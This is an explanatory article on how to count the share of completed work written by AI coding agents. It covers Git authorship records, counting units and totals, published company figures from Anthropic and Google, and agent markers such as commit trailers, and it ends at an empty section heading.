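# Measuring how much completed work is written by AI agents

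## What counts as an agent, a deliverable and a record of authorship

The agent-authored share is the proportion of an organisation's finished work that AI agents mainly produced. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, for instance by finding a bug, editing the files and testing the repair. A deliverable is a finished piece of work that someone has accepted for use, such as a merged code change, a closed support case or an issued report. The share is the number of agent-authored deliverables, or their weighted total, divided by the same figure for all deliverables of that kind in the same period. Companies publish similar percentages for their code, though they count different things. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding which deliverables count as agent-authored.

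### One change from request to merge

Suppose an online shop rejects postcodes when customers type a space after them. Ruth, a developer there, writes a description of the fault and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent searches the shop's code, finds the function that checks addresses, edits it, adds a test and runs the whole test suite. One test fails, so the agent corrects its edit, runs the suite again and submits the change. A second agent, which reviews every proposed change, comments that telephone numbers have the same fault, and the first agent fixes that as well. Ruth's colleague Owen approves the result, and Ruth merges it into the shop's code.

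Most of these steps leave an entry in Git, a version control system that stores the history of a set of files, or on GitHub, the website where many teams keep their Git projects and discuss changes to them. The agent saves its work as commits, which Git's documentation defines as single points in a project's history. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* explains that the standard listing gives each commit's identifying checksum, its author's name and email address, a date and a message, and that another option shows the lines the commit added and removed.

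Git records a commit's author and committer separately. The author is the person who originally wrote the work, and the committer is the person who last applied it, so when an outsider sends in a patch and a core member applies it, both get credit. The commit message can also end with trailers, which Git's manual describes as lines resembling email headers, such as "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and address. Trailers are only text, so whoever writes the message, person or agent, can include them or leave them out.

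Suppose the agent made three commits for the postcodes and a fourth for the telephone numbers, then submitted them together as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the main code. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone with read access can review a pull request and either comment, approve or request changes. The second agent commented and Owen approved. Administrators can require approvals before merging.

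GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three ways to merge. An ordinary merge keeps all four of the agent's commits and adds a fifth that joins them to the main branch. A rebase adds the four to the main branch one at a time, rewriting them and updating the committer information. A squash merge combines the four into one, so the originals do not appear separately on the main branch. GitHub drafts the combined commit's message from the pull request's title, description or commits, depending on the settings, and the person merging can edit the draft. A trailer that the agent wrote on its second commit may therefore never reach the main branch.

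The postcode repair is one deliverable, but it can appear in the main history as five commits, four or one, depending on which option Ruth picked. A pull request can also be marked "merged" without anyone having approved it. If its commits reach the main branch by another route, GitHub marks it as merged even if it never met the branch's protection rules. GitHub describes such cases as uncommon.

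### Autocomplete, chat assistants and agents

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT) that runs in a loop with access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the task description. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request to do something such as open a file or run a command. The harness runs the tool, sometimes after asking the user for permission, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. In the shop's case, the failed test came back to the model through this loop, so the agent could correct its mistake without Ruth.

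Autocomplete suggests the next line or block to a person typing in an editor. The editor selects in advance which parts of the code the model sees, whereas an agent can search for what it needs. A basic chat assistant answers questions in a separate window, and the person copies over whatever seems useful. With either tool, a person adds each piece of text to the file, while an agent itself carries out the steps between the request and the finished change.

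The line between agents and autocomplete is less firm in practice, partly because developers can adjust how much autonomy a tool has. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes permissions that let a developer choose whether each of an agent's tools is always allowed, requires approval each time, or is forbidden. A developer who inspects and accepts every edit is working much as they would with autocomplete. With every permission switched on, the same product may produce a finished pull request an hour later. Product names do not help much either, because "Copilot" has meant GitHub's code-completion assistant since 2021 and is now also the name of an agent that works in the cloud.

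Authorship is harder to assign when one person uses autocomplete, a chat assistant and an agent on the same file. Suppose Owen spends a day on the shop's invoicing code. In the morning, autocomplete finishes about half the lines he types, and he pastes in a date formula from a chat assistant. After lunch he hands the file to an agent, which reorganises it and writes tests. He then rewrites a dozen of the agent's lines by hand and saves all of this work as one commit under his own name.

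Git will show one author and a list of changed lines. It displays a moved line as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, so code that Owen typed in the morning can look like new code after the agent moves it. Git's "blame" command traces each line to the commit that last touched it, but as Thoughtworks noted in *Agent Trace* (2026), such tools don't capture whether a human, an AI or both changed the line. If Owen had committed his work after each stage, more of the day would be recoverable, but few people organise their commits to make later measurement easier.

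### Who wrote it, who asked, who checked and who answers

In the postcode repair, an agent wrote the code, one person asked for it and another checked it. Someone also answers for the code, meaning that they have to deal with the consequences if it is wrong or contains code that the shop had no right to use. When people typed all their own code, the author field usually showed who wrote a change and gave a fair idea of who would answer for it. Using agents separates these roles, and a single label can easily conflate them.

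A commit's co-author may be the agent that wrote the code or the person who requested it, depending on the tool. Many agents leave the user as the commit's author and add themselves in a "Co-authored-by" trailer. When Copilot's cloud agent makes a commit, Copilot appears as the author, and GitHub marks the developer who requested the work as the co-author. Anyone who counts co-authors without knowing which tool made each commit will therefore count agents and requesters together.

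Search results have the same problem. Since June 2026, searching for pull requests by author has returned both the ones a person opened directly and the ones Copilot opened on that person's behalf (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026). GitHub scheduled the same change to its API for July 16, so an analyst who ran the same API query in June and August could have got a higher count for the same person even if nobody had changed how they worked.

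Even the requester can be hard to identify. GitHub lets users set Copilot's agent to run on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as a new issue (a bug report or task description), without a person starting each run. If the shop had such an automation, a customer service clerk who reported the postcode fault would have started the agent, perhaps without knowing it existed. It seems more sensible to attribute the request to whoever defined the automation, possibly months earlier, but a record of the individual run may not make that obvious.

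GitHub does separate requesting work from checking it in one respect. Where a project requires approvals, a person who asked Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval toward the required number. In a project with this rule, Ruth could not have met the requirement by approving the pull request she asked for, so Owen's approval was necessary. His approval alone does not show whether he read the code closely.

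Human review means that a person examines the work before it is accepted, so the second agent's comment does not count. The distinction matters for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which now has a code-review bot named Sashiko. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that kernel developers run several leading models on each patch to weed out problems that a model has invented. A patch can therefore collect a lot of commentary before any person has looked at it.

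The Linux kernel is the clearest case of a project that records who is responsible for the code. Its contributors add a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this trailer. It requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, make sure that it meets the licensing requirements, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

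A sign-off can mean either that the signer helped to develop the patch or that the patch passed through the signer's hands, according to the documentation for Gerrit, a code review tool, so it doesn't prove authorship. "Acked-by" is a less formal trailer for someone who did neither but has at least reviewed the patch and accepts it. One patch can record several roles. Christian Brauner wrote a patch that Jonathan Corbet posted to the kernel's mailing list (Corbet, 2026, *coding-assistants*). Both signed it off, and three other developers appear in "Reviewed-by" trailers.

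That patch was itself about how to label AI help. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the AI tool and model version. Brauner proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the names gave software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, pointed out that an agent could easily learn to add notes on how it had helped, such as "design, codegen, tests". Such notes would have given reviewers more information than a model number does.

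In October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the trailer and keep the human sign-off. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the trailer on 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. That figure is not directly comparable because it refers to people rather than changes, but LWN also thought the real share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher than 10%.

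Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a disclosure rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. His position makes sense for a project whose main aim is to have a person answer for each change. But it means that the kernel's trailers can be used to identify that person and not to calculate how much of the code agents wrote.

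### Agent-authored work, AI-assisted work and provenance

An agent-authored deliverable is one that an AI agent mainly produced, under a stated rule for how much human writing it can contain. If an agent wrote a 100-line change and a person then rewrote 12 of the lines, the change is agent-authored under a rule that allows 20% human lines but not under one that allows 10%. AI-assisted is the wider category and covers every deliverable with any AI output. It includes the 100-line change under either rule, as well as a change that a person typed except for one line of autocomplete. Any count of AI-assisted work will therefore be at least as large as the count of agent-authored work for the same period, and it could be several times larger where most developers have autocomplete switched on.

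Agent markers are visible signs that an agent took part, such as a commit trailer, a bot account, a branch name or a note in the description. They seldom show how much the agent did. A provenance record, saved during the work, shows which person, agent and model produced which part. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a step towards this. Each commit by Copilot's agent carries a trailer that links to the full session log, so a reviewer or auditor can trace how the change was made. OpenAI's Codex agent also keeps detailed traces of its prompts and tool calls, but Robbes and colleagues found that the links to them require a login to OpenAI's servers, so the public can't see them.

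*Agent Trace*, a draft specification proposed by the coding-tool company Cursor, is an attempt at a common format for recording authorship. It classifies the origin of each addition, modification or deletion of code as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, and a rule about how much human writing to allow would often need to distinguish these nearly opposite cases. The "AI" type alone also does not distinguish an agent from autocomplete. "Unknown" may be the most useful type for calculating a share, because it keeps work of uncertain origin from being counted as human by default.

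Without such records, the finished code shows little about how it was written. The prompt is usually missing, unless someone assigned the agent a written issue, as Ruth did. Commits also rarely show whether a developer watched the agent closely or edited its code before saving it.

Most of the evidence comes from software because version control keeps a dated history of who changed what, much of it public, and because agents, unlike autocomplete, often leave markers in that history. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of agents, but no comparable record exists for most support cases or written reports.

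## How the choice of unit and total changes the percentage

The agent-authored share is a weighted average, and so is nearly every percentage that companies publish about their code, even if nobody wrote the formula down. Each deliverable gets a weight, which sets how much it counts, and an agent fraction between 0 and 1, which is the part of it that agents produced. To find the share, multiply the two for each deliverable, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights:

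share = Σ (weight × agent fraction) ÷ Σ weight

Suppose a team finishes three changes, and an agent wrote all of the first, half of the second and none of the third. If the changes count equally, the agent's share is (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or 50%. If they are weighted by length, and the first is ten times as long as each of the others, the share is (10 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 12, or about 88%.

Anyone who applies the formula has to decide what counts as one deliverable (a line, a commit, a pull request or a whole task) and how to weight it. They also have to decide how much of a deliverable an agent must write for it to count as agent-authored, and which work to include in the total.

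### Five percentages from one month's work

Suppose the developers at the online shop merge 10 changes in a month, adding 2,000 lines. Agents wrote three changes entirely and parts of three more. The hours in the table are estimates of how long the work would have taken people by hand.

| Merged changes | Added lines | Agents' lines | Estimated hours | Agents' part of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
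| Three that agents wrote alone | 900 | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| One mixed change, mostly tests | 400 | 380 | 12 | 11 |
| One mixed change to the search page | 250 | 200 | 13 | 8 |
| One mixed change to the payment code | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Four that people wrote alone | 350 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,500 | 100 | 40 |

In the same month, agents wrote 3,000 lines of scripts that nobody merged, for example to draw a chart once or to check a data file. The shop could publish any of five figures from these records.

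| What the shop counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that agents wrote entirely | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Estimated human hours | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Changes with any agent-written line | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Merged lines | 1,500 ÷ 2,000 | 75% |
| All lines, including unmerged scripts | 4,500 ÷ 5,000 | 90% |

All five percentages are arithmetically correct. The 30% and the 60% use the same unit, weight and total, and differ only in the authorship threshold. A rule that agents must have written most of the lines would give 50%, because it counts the tests and the search page but not the payment code. The shop could also skip the threshold and average the agent fractions of the ten changes, which gives 49.5%.

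Agents account for 75% of lines but 40% of hours because they took the long, repetitive changes. The three changes they wrote alone added 45 lines for each estimated hour of human work, while the four that people wrote added about eight. Hours are probably closer to what most readers mean by "work", but they are much harder to measure. No person wrote the agents' 1,500 lines, so someone has to guess how long a person would have taken to write them.

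A different unit can move the figure just as far. If the shop rebases the three changes that agents wrote alone, which have four commits each, and squashes each of the other seven into one commit, then 12 of the 19 commits on the main branch are written entirely by agents, or 63%. If those three changes were all steps in one task, such as replacing an outdated library, and each of the other seven was a separate task, agents alone completed one task in eight, or about 13%.

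The 90% comes from enlarging the total. Most of the scripts are not deliverables in the ordinary sense, since nobody accepted them into the shop's code and nobody will maintain them. But they were useful to whoever ran them, so leaving them out hides some of what agents did.

The total can also contain lines that neither a person nor an AI wrote. Many projects save files that ordinary software generates, such as a list of the exact version of every library the project uses. If 200 of the shop's merged lines were of this kind, excluding them would make the agents' share 1,500 ÷ 1,800, or 83%.

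JetBrains, which makes programming tools, defines its "AI contribution rate" as the number of committed AI-generated lines divided by the total number of committed AI-generated and human-authored lines. That total can include code that is never merged. The rate covers all AI tools, so it would include autocomplete and can't be used as the agent-authored share without a further breakdown.

### Anthropic's figures from 2025 to 2026

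Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more of these percentages than most. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

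Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post by an AI safety research group, estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams but something like 50% across the company. It drew on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, would probably bring the company-wide figure closer to 90% than to 50%.

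That 50% is an outsider's rough estimate, but under the formula both numbers could easily be true. If AI wrote 90% of the lines on a third of the teams and 30% on the rest, and all the teams merged equal amounts, the average would be exactly 50%. Counting unmerged scripts could then raise the share to 90%. If AI wrote all of those scripts, Anthropic's staff would have needed four lines of them for every merged line.

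The total is especially hard to define at an AI company, because models write large amounts of code during training. Redwood Research excluded this code, along with code that is really training data for other models. It included any code that human employees sometimes write or might otherwise have written, even if they would have written far less of it. If the total included every line models produced, the AI share would presumably be close to 100%, and readers would learn very little from it about how the company's staff work.

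In January 2026, Anthropic's *Measure Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported that 70–90% of code across teams was written "with Claude Code assistance". Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and the word "assistance" makes this a measure of AI-assisted work. The announcement doesn't specify whether the range is the spread between teams or a rough company-wide estimate. It introduced a product that counts both pull requests and lines by matching agent sessions to code on GitHub. The product includes only code where Anthropic has high confidence that the agent was involved. This is a cautious test of whether the agent took part, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much the agent wrote.

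The same day, Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. Cherny's 100% covers only his own output, so it doesn't conflict with the company's 70–90%. Including colleagues who still typed some of their code would lower the percentage.

In May 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast that "90 plus percent of our code is actually written by Claude Code" (Business Today, 2026). TechSpot grouped the remark with announcements from Google, Microsoft and Snap and compared them to a fight over bragging rights.

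A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a lower figure for the same month, reporting that Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company merged. According to a footnote, the estimates of 90% or more from Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. The Next Web used the measured figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline and the 80% in the article.

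If Claude wrote all of the scripts and experimental code, one line of such code for every merged line would raise Claude's share from 80% to 90%. That ratio seems plausible for a research company.

The footnote is the most precise account that Anthropic has given. It defines the unit as a line and the total as lines merged to production, and it describes two errors that lower the result. The company's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote either. In the shop's case, missing 300 of the agents' 1,500 lines would cut the share from 75% to 60%.

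Anthropic doesn't say whether comments, blank lines and tests count, or how it treats a line that Claude wrote and a person then edited. Counting edited lines as Claude's could raise the figure. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the attribution gaps, or separate code that an agent wrote on its own from code that a person requested a few lines at a time.

The company's latest figure is less precise. According to its prospectus, the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Claude made more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't state how much of the code reaches production without human edits. *Anthropic's internal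 Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) cites the same 90% from an amended version of the filing.

The increase from 80% in May to 90% in September may well be real, given how quickly the models improved over the summer. But if "contributions" are commits or pull requests, or include experimental code, some of the increase comes from the change of unit or total. The finance chief had already said "90 plus" in May.

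The threshold for counting work as done by AI can change the percentage even more. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, September 2026) reported a measure of research and development tasks instead of code. Claude led 26% of the work, but did at least large chunks of over 90% of it.

### Google and other companies

Google explained its counting method clearly in June 2024, but for a different measure from the one that later made headlines. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) describes the company's code completion, a form of autocomplete. The number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions was divided by the sum of accepted and manually typed characters, excluding pasted text, which gave 50%.

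This formula measures activity in the editor, before review or merging, and does not cover agents. A suggestion that an engineer accepts and then deletes a minute later seems to count in full.

Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code", which engineers then reviewed and accepted, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that "all new code" is a larger total than typed and accepted characters, not that Google's engineers halved their use of AI over the summer. If an engineer types 400 characters, accepts 400 from the AI and pastes in another 800, AI supplied 50% under the June formula but 25% of all the characters added to the file. Google has not confirmed what caused the difference.

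Jacobs' *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the "new code" figure then rose to about 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Each time, Google added that engineers review or approve the code. Google has not explained publicly whether it counts lines, commits or merged changes, or how it classifies a change that a person and an AI wrote together. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the percentages cover only Google's own new code, not its existing code or the wider industry.

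If Google kept the same method throughout, a rise from 25% to 75% in eighteen months is a real and very large change, but it doesn't show how much of the code came from agents. In 2024 "generated by AI" probably meant mostly autocomplete. By 2026 Google's AI was also carrying out migrations, which move a large body of code to a new library or language. One migration can change so many lines that a handful could outweigh months of ordinary changes in a line count.

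By October 2026 Pichai was calling the figure "like meaningless", because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches (Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). This is a good objection to measuring the AI-assisted share, which stays at 100% once every change involves some AI. The agent-authored share avoids this problem because it includes changes that an agent carried out alone but not those where the agent only suggested a variable name.

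Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* describes what Google tracks instead of AI's share of the code. In the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse about a third fewer of them. If both figures are plain counts, reversals per change fell by nearly half. These figures are better measures of whether the tools help, but some faulty changes take longer than four weeks to cause trouble. The figures also don't measure how much of the code AI wrote, and Mint rightly cautions that they don't isolate AI's effect.

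Other companies have published even less. AIxploria's *75% of Google's New Code Is Now AI-Generated*, not an especially strong source, gives Snap's share as 65% of new code and reports that Meta has set internal targets. The article doesn't give the unit behind Snap's figure or the rule for counting code as AI-generated, so we can't tell whether Snap's share would be higher or lower than Google's 75% if both were measured the same way. Targets such as Meta's describe what managers want to happen and shouldn't be listed with measured shares.

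### Why more agent code doesn't always mean less human work

The percentage of new code written by AI is a share of a total that AI can increase. As a reader who commented on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put it, "The denominator isn't fixed." If a tool is good at writing a certain type of code, people will ask for more of that type than they used to. That code could grow to 90% of all new code while replacing only a little of what people wrote before.

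Automated tests and small tools for plotting data are obvious examples. Another commenter had often seen small changes in which comments, tests and extra error handling took up five times as many lines as the code that did the job, but thought the additional lines usually had a little value. A more sceptical developer described AI-written code in which three quarters of the entry points for other programs were never used.

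Suppose people wrote all of a team's code before it had agents. If the team now produces *g* times as much code as it did then, and agents write a share *s* of what it now produces, people write *g* × (1 − *s*) times as much code as they did before.

For the shop, *s* is 75% of merged lines. If the developers used to merge 2,000 lines a month, *g* is 1, and people now write a quarter of what they used to. If they used to merge 500 lines, *g* is 4, and people write as much as before. The shop would publish 75% in both cases, even though agents replaced 1,500 lines of human work a month in the first and none in the second.

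Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote at most a few percent of it. If Claude's share in 2026 was exactly 80%, the amount of code it didn't write would be 8 × 0.2, or about 1.6 times the 2024 amount per engineer. The amount Claude didn't write would be smaller than in 2024 only if its share was above about 87.5%, and the reported share, "more than 80%", could be above or below that.

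The prospectus gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter, again compared with 2024. At a share of 90%, the code that Claude didn't write would be about 4.5 times the 2024 amount, and the share would have to be nearly 98% for that code to fall below the 2024 amount. This calculation is only suggestive, because it combines two measures that may use different units.

Anthropic's engineers are probably not writing more code by hand now than they did in 2024. One employee Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. Some of the remaining code must be Claude's work that the attribution system missed, and some is auto-generated. So the published percentages can't be used to work out how much human coding Claude has replaced, even at the company that has disclosed the most.

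The value of code doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to its amount. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists the 45-fold rise in code beside revenue per employee, which rose nearly fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Revenue depends on far more than programming, so it doesn't measure what the code was worth. Still, few people would argue that each engineer became 45 times as valuable, and Anthropic says its earlier eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

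Weighting work by the hours a person would have needed corrects for code that is long but easy to write. It doesn't show how much human work the agents replaced, because some of what they do is clearly useful but would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Weighting by hours would add those four years to the agents' total, although Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on it.

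The share is also a poor measure of how much faster a team works. If the agents' part of the work took people no time, a team whose agents did a share *s* of the work, measured in hours, would be 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast. The shop's 40% of hours gives at most 1.67 times, while mistakenly using the 75% of lines would give 4 times. But agents do take up people's time. If the developers spend ten hours writing requests and checking results, the month's work takes them 70 hours instead of 100, and they are only 1.43 times as fast.

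Redwood Research guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that committed code has to meet a developer's standards, and would have been surprised if the engineers were less than four times as productive. Later evidence somewhat favors the reader's view. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI, on work they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate it. The poll also covered work other than code and concerned a much stronger model than those of October 2025, so it doesn't show that Redwood's guess was wrong at the time.

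Finally, an average doesn't show which code the agents wrote or how closely people directed them. One commenter imagined a company with nine simple web applications written entirely by AI and a tenth project, containing its most valuable algorithms, written by hand. If the ten are equally long, AI wrote 90% of the code. Another commenter reported that Claude wrote over 90% of their lines of code, but under fairly close direction, and that it did anything interesting by itself perhaps 10% of the time.

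### Why merged lines are still worth counting

Despite criticising the 90% claim at length, Redwood Research concluded that the share of merged lines has some predictive value and might be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the overall gain in speed. Version control already stores the lines, and merging filters out code that nobody wanted to keep. Measuring hours requires someone's judgement for every change, and unmerged scripts often leave no record.

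The count is most useful for tracking one organisation over time. Anthropic puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. Gaps in attribution, auto-generated files and longer tests could shift either number a lot, but they could hardly account for an increase that large by themselves. Comparing Google's 75% with Anthropic's 80% is much less informative, because unknown differences in method could easily be larger than the five-point gap.

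The number of merged lines also helps a shop plan how many reviewers it needs, regardless of how much human work those lines replaced. If agents add 1,500 lines of tests that nobody would have written by hand, the shop has saved no labour, but the total has grown by 1,500 lines that could contain mistakes.

How people use the tools can also distort the count. Redwood Research says that staff at an AI company may use its models as much as possible to learn how to use them or to test the product, which raises the share faster than output. Targets for AI use could have the same effect elsewhere. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

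### What a published figure should state

Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its AI-written share in an official document and explain how it measured the figure and what the figure included. The footnote in *When AI builds itself* later gave some of these details. The worked example suggests what a complete explanation would need.

Anyone who publishes a percentage should give its unit and weight, so that readers know whether 75% refers to lines, changes or hours. They should also explain the authorship rule, including whether autocomplete counts and how they count code written by both a person and an agent. They should define the total by stating the period, the projects covered, and whether unmerged scripts and auto-generated files are included. If the percentage applies only to certain teams, they should name those teams or give the average for the whole company.

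Alongside the percentage, a report should give the amount of agent-written work and the total, preferably with the same figures for an earlier period, because the percentage alone can't show whether the total grew. It should also give the amount of work whose origin is unknown. The share is lowest if all of that work is counted as human-written and highest if it is all counted as agent-written.

The shop can report all of this in a short paragraph: "In May, coding agents wrote at least 1,500 of the 2,000 lines we added to our main branch, or 75%. A year earlier, they wrote none of the 500 lines we added. We count tests but not autocomplete, auto-generated files or unmerged scripts. Lines that a person edited count as human. We have no record of who wrote 100 of the lines from this May, so the true share could be as high as 80%."

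## Labels that coding tools attach to finished work

The shop can report that agents wrote "at least 1,500" lines only if it has some record of which lines those were. Outsiders can rarely see such records, so they rely on agent markers, such as trailers and bot accounts. Anyone can search public projects for them, and most studies of agents on GitHub begin this way. But whether a marker appears depends on the tool, its settings and how someone merges the change, so the number of markers can rise or fall while the amount of work agents do stays the same.

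### How a marker gets onto a change

Suppose Ruth runs Claude Code on her own computer to make the postcode repair. The agent edits the files and commits them with a message that by default includes the trailer "Co-Authored-By: Claude", but Ruth is still the commit's author. If she gave the job to Devin, an agent that works mainly in the cloud, Devin would commit the code and open the pull request from its own bot account. OpenAI's Codex would leave commits that look like Ruth's own, and the only sign of the agent might be the name of the branch, the separate copy of the project's history where it made the change.

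A bot account is the strongest of these signs because, unlike a trailer or a branch name, it doesn't depend on text that people can change.

In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues searched commits made up to August 2026 for traces of five agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes which accounts open the agents' pull requests. The following summary of the traces each tool usually leaves draws on both papers and on the findings of Robbes and colleagues on Codex.

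| Agent | Account that opens the pull request | Usual marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The developer's | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" trailer |
| Copilot's cloud agent | A bot's | "Copilot" as the commit's author |
| Cursor | Usually the developer's | "cursoragent" as the commit's author, or a trailer |
| Devin | A bot's | "devin-ai-integration[bot]" as the commit's author |
| Jules (Google) | A bot's | "google-labs-jules[bot]" as the commit's author |
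| Codex | The developer's | Branch name or pull request label, with nothing on most commits |

Users can change several of these defaults. Claude Code lets them replace its trailer with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Codex has a setting for the prefix it puts on branch names.

These differences can decide which agent appears to do the most work. AIDev is a public dataset of pull requests from coding agents. In the version that *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed, Codex accounts for 64.9% of 33,580 agent pull requests and Claude Code for 1.4%. Horikawa and colleagues counted commits instead and had to leave out Codex because their rules couldn't identify it. Claude Code made 83% of the agent commits they found. The two datasets also cover different periods, so some of the reversal may be real, but a ranking based on commit trailers favours agents that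 sign their commits.

### How VS Code's default changed in 2026

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's code editor. In March 2026, version 1.110 introduced a setting that adds the trailer "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits containing AI-generated code. The setting was off by default.

It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that a Microsoft product manager proposed changing the default for VS Code's Copilot co-author setting from "off" to "all". The "all" option is the broadest and covers any commit where AI played a part, including autocomplete. A colleague merged the change on April 16 without a release note, and users who had never changed the setting then had Copilot listed as a co-author.

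Some complaints were about the setting working as designed. In *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, one developer got the trailer after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and another got it after accepting a typo correction. The first argued that by this standard every tool that reformats code should also be a co-author.

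Developers also complained that Copilot was credited for work it had not done. Some reported the trailer on their commits even though they had disabled VS Code's AI features. One discarded Copilot's suggested commit message, wrote a new one and still found Copilot in the history. VS Code added the trailer after developers finished editing the message, so they could not see and delete it before committing.

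When heise's *WTF* tested version 1.118, the default was "chatAndAgent", which, judging by its name, no longer covered autocomplete. Microsoft then restored "off" as the default for version 1.119 and fixed the bug that had credited Copilot for other people's work. The employee who merged the April change apologised for not reviewing it closely enough and said some customers expect an editor to label AI-generated code. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who worried about appearing to use an AI tool their employer hadn't approved.

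Suppose the shop's developers all use VS Code with its default settings and make 100 commits every month. A chat assistant or agent contributes to 20, autocomplete alone contributes to another 40, and the remaining 40 contain no AI output. Even if the editor never credits Copilot by mistake, the number of commits with the trailer changes each time VS Code changes the default.

| VS Code's default | Commits with the trailer |
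|---|---|
| "off" (March) | 0 of 100 |
| "all" (after the April change) | 60 of 100 |
| "chatAndAgent" (version 1.118) | 20 of 100 |
| "off" (version 1.119) | 0 of 100 |

In these figures, AI's share of the shop's commits appears to jump to 60% and then fall sharply, although nobody changed how they worked. Anyone who tracks markers over time therefore needs to check the tools' release histories before explaining a sudden rise or fall.

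How much the episode would distort a study depends on when the study collected its data and how it searched for agents' commits. Robbes and colleagues collected their data in February 2026, before the setting existed. Horikawa and colleagues attributed a commit to Copilot only if Copilot's own account was the author, so they would not have counted a developer's commit with the VS Code trailer. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched commits from 2025 for "copilot" among both authors and co-authors. The same search in late April 2026 would have included the developer who accepted one variable name among the users of coding agents.

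### What researchers find when they count markers

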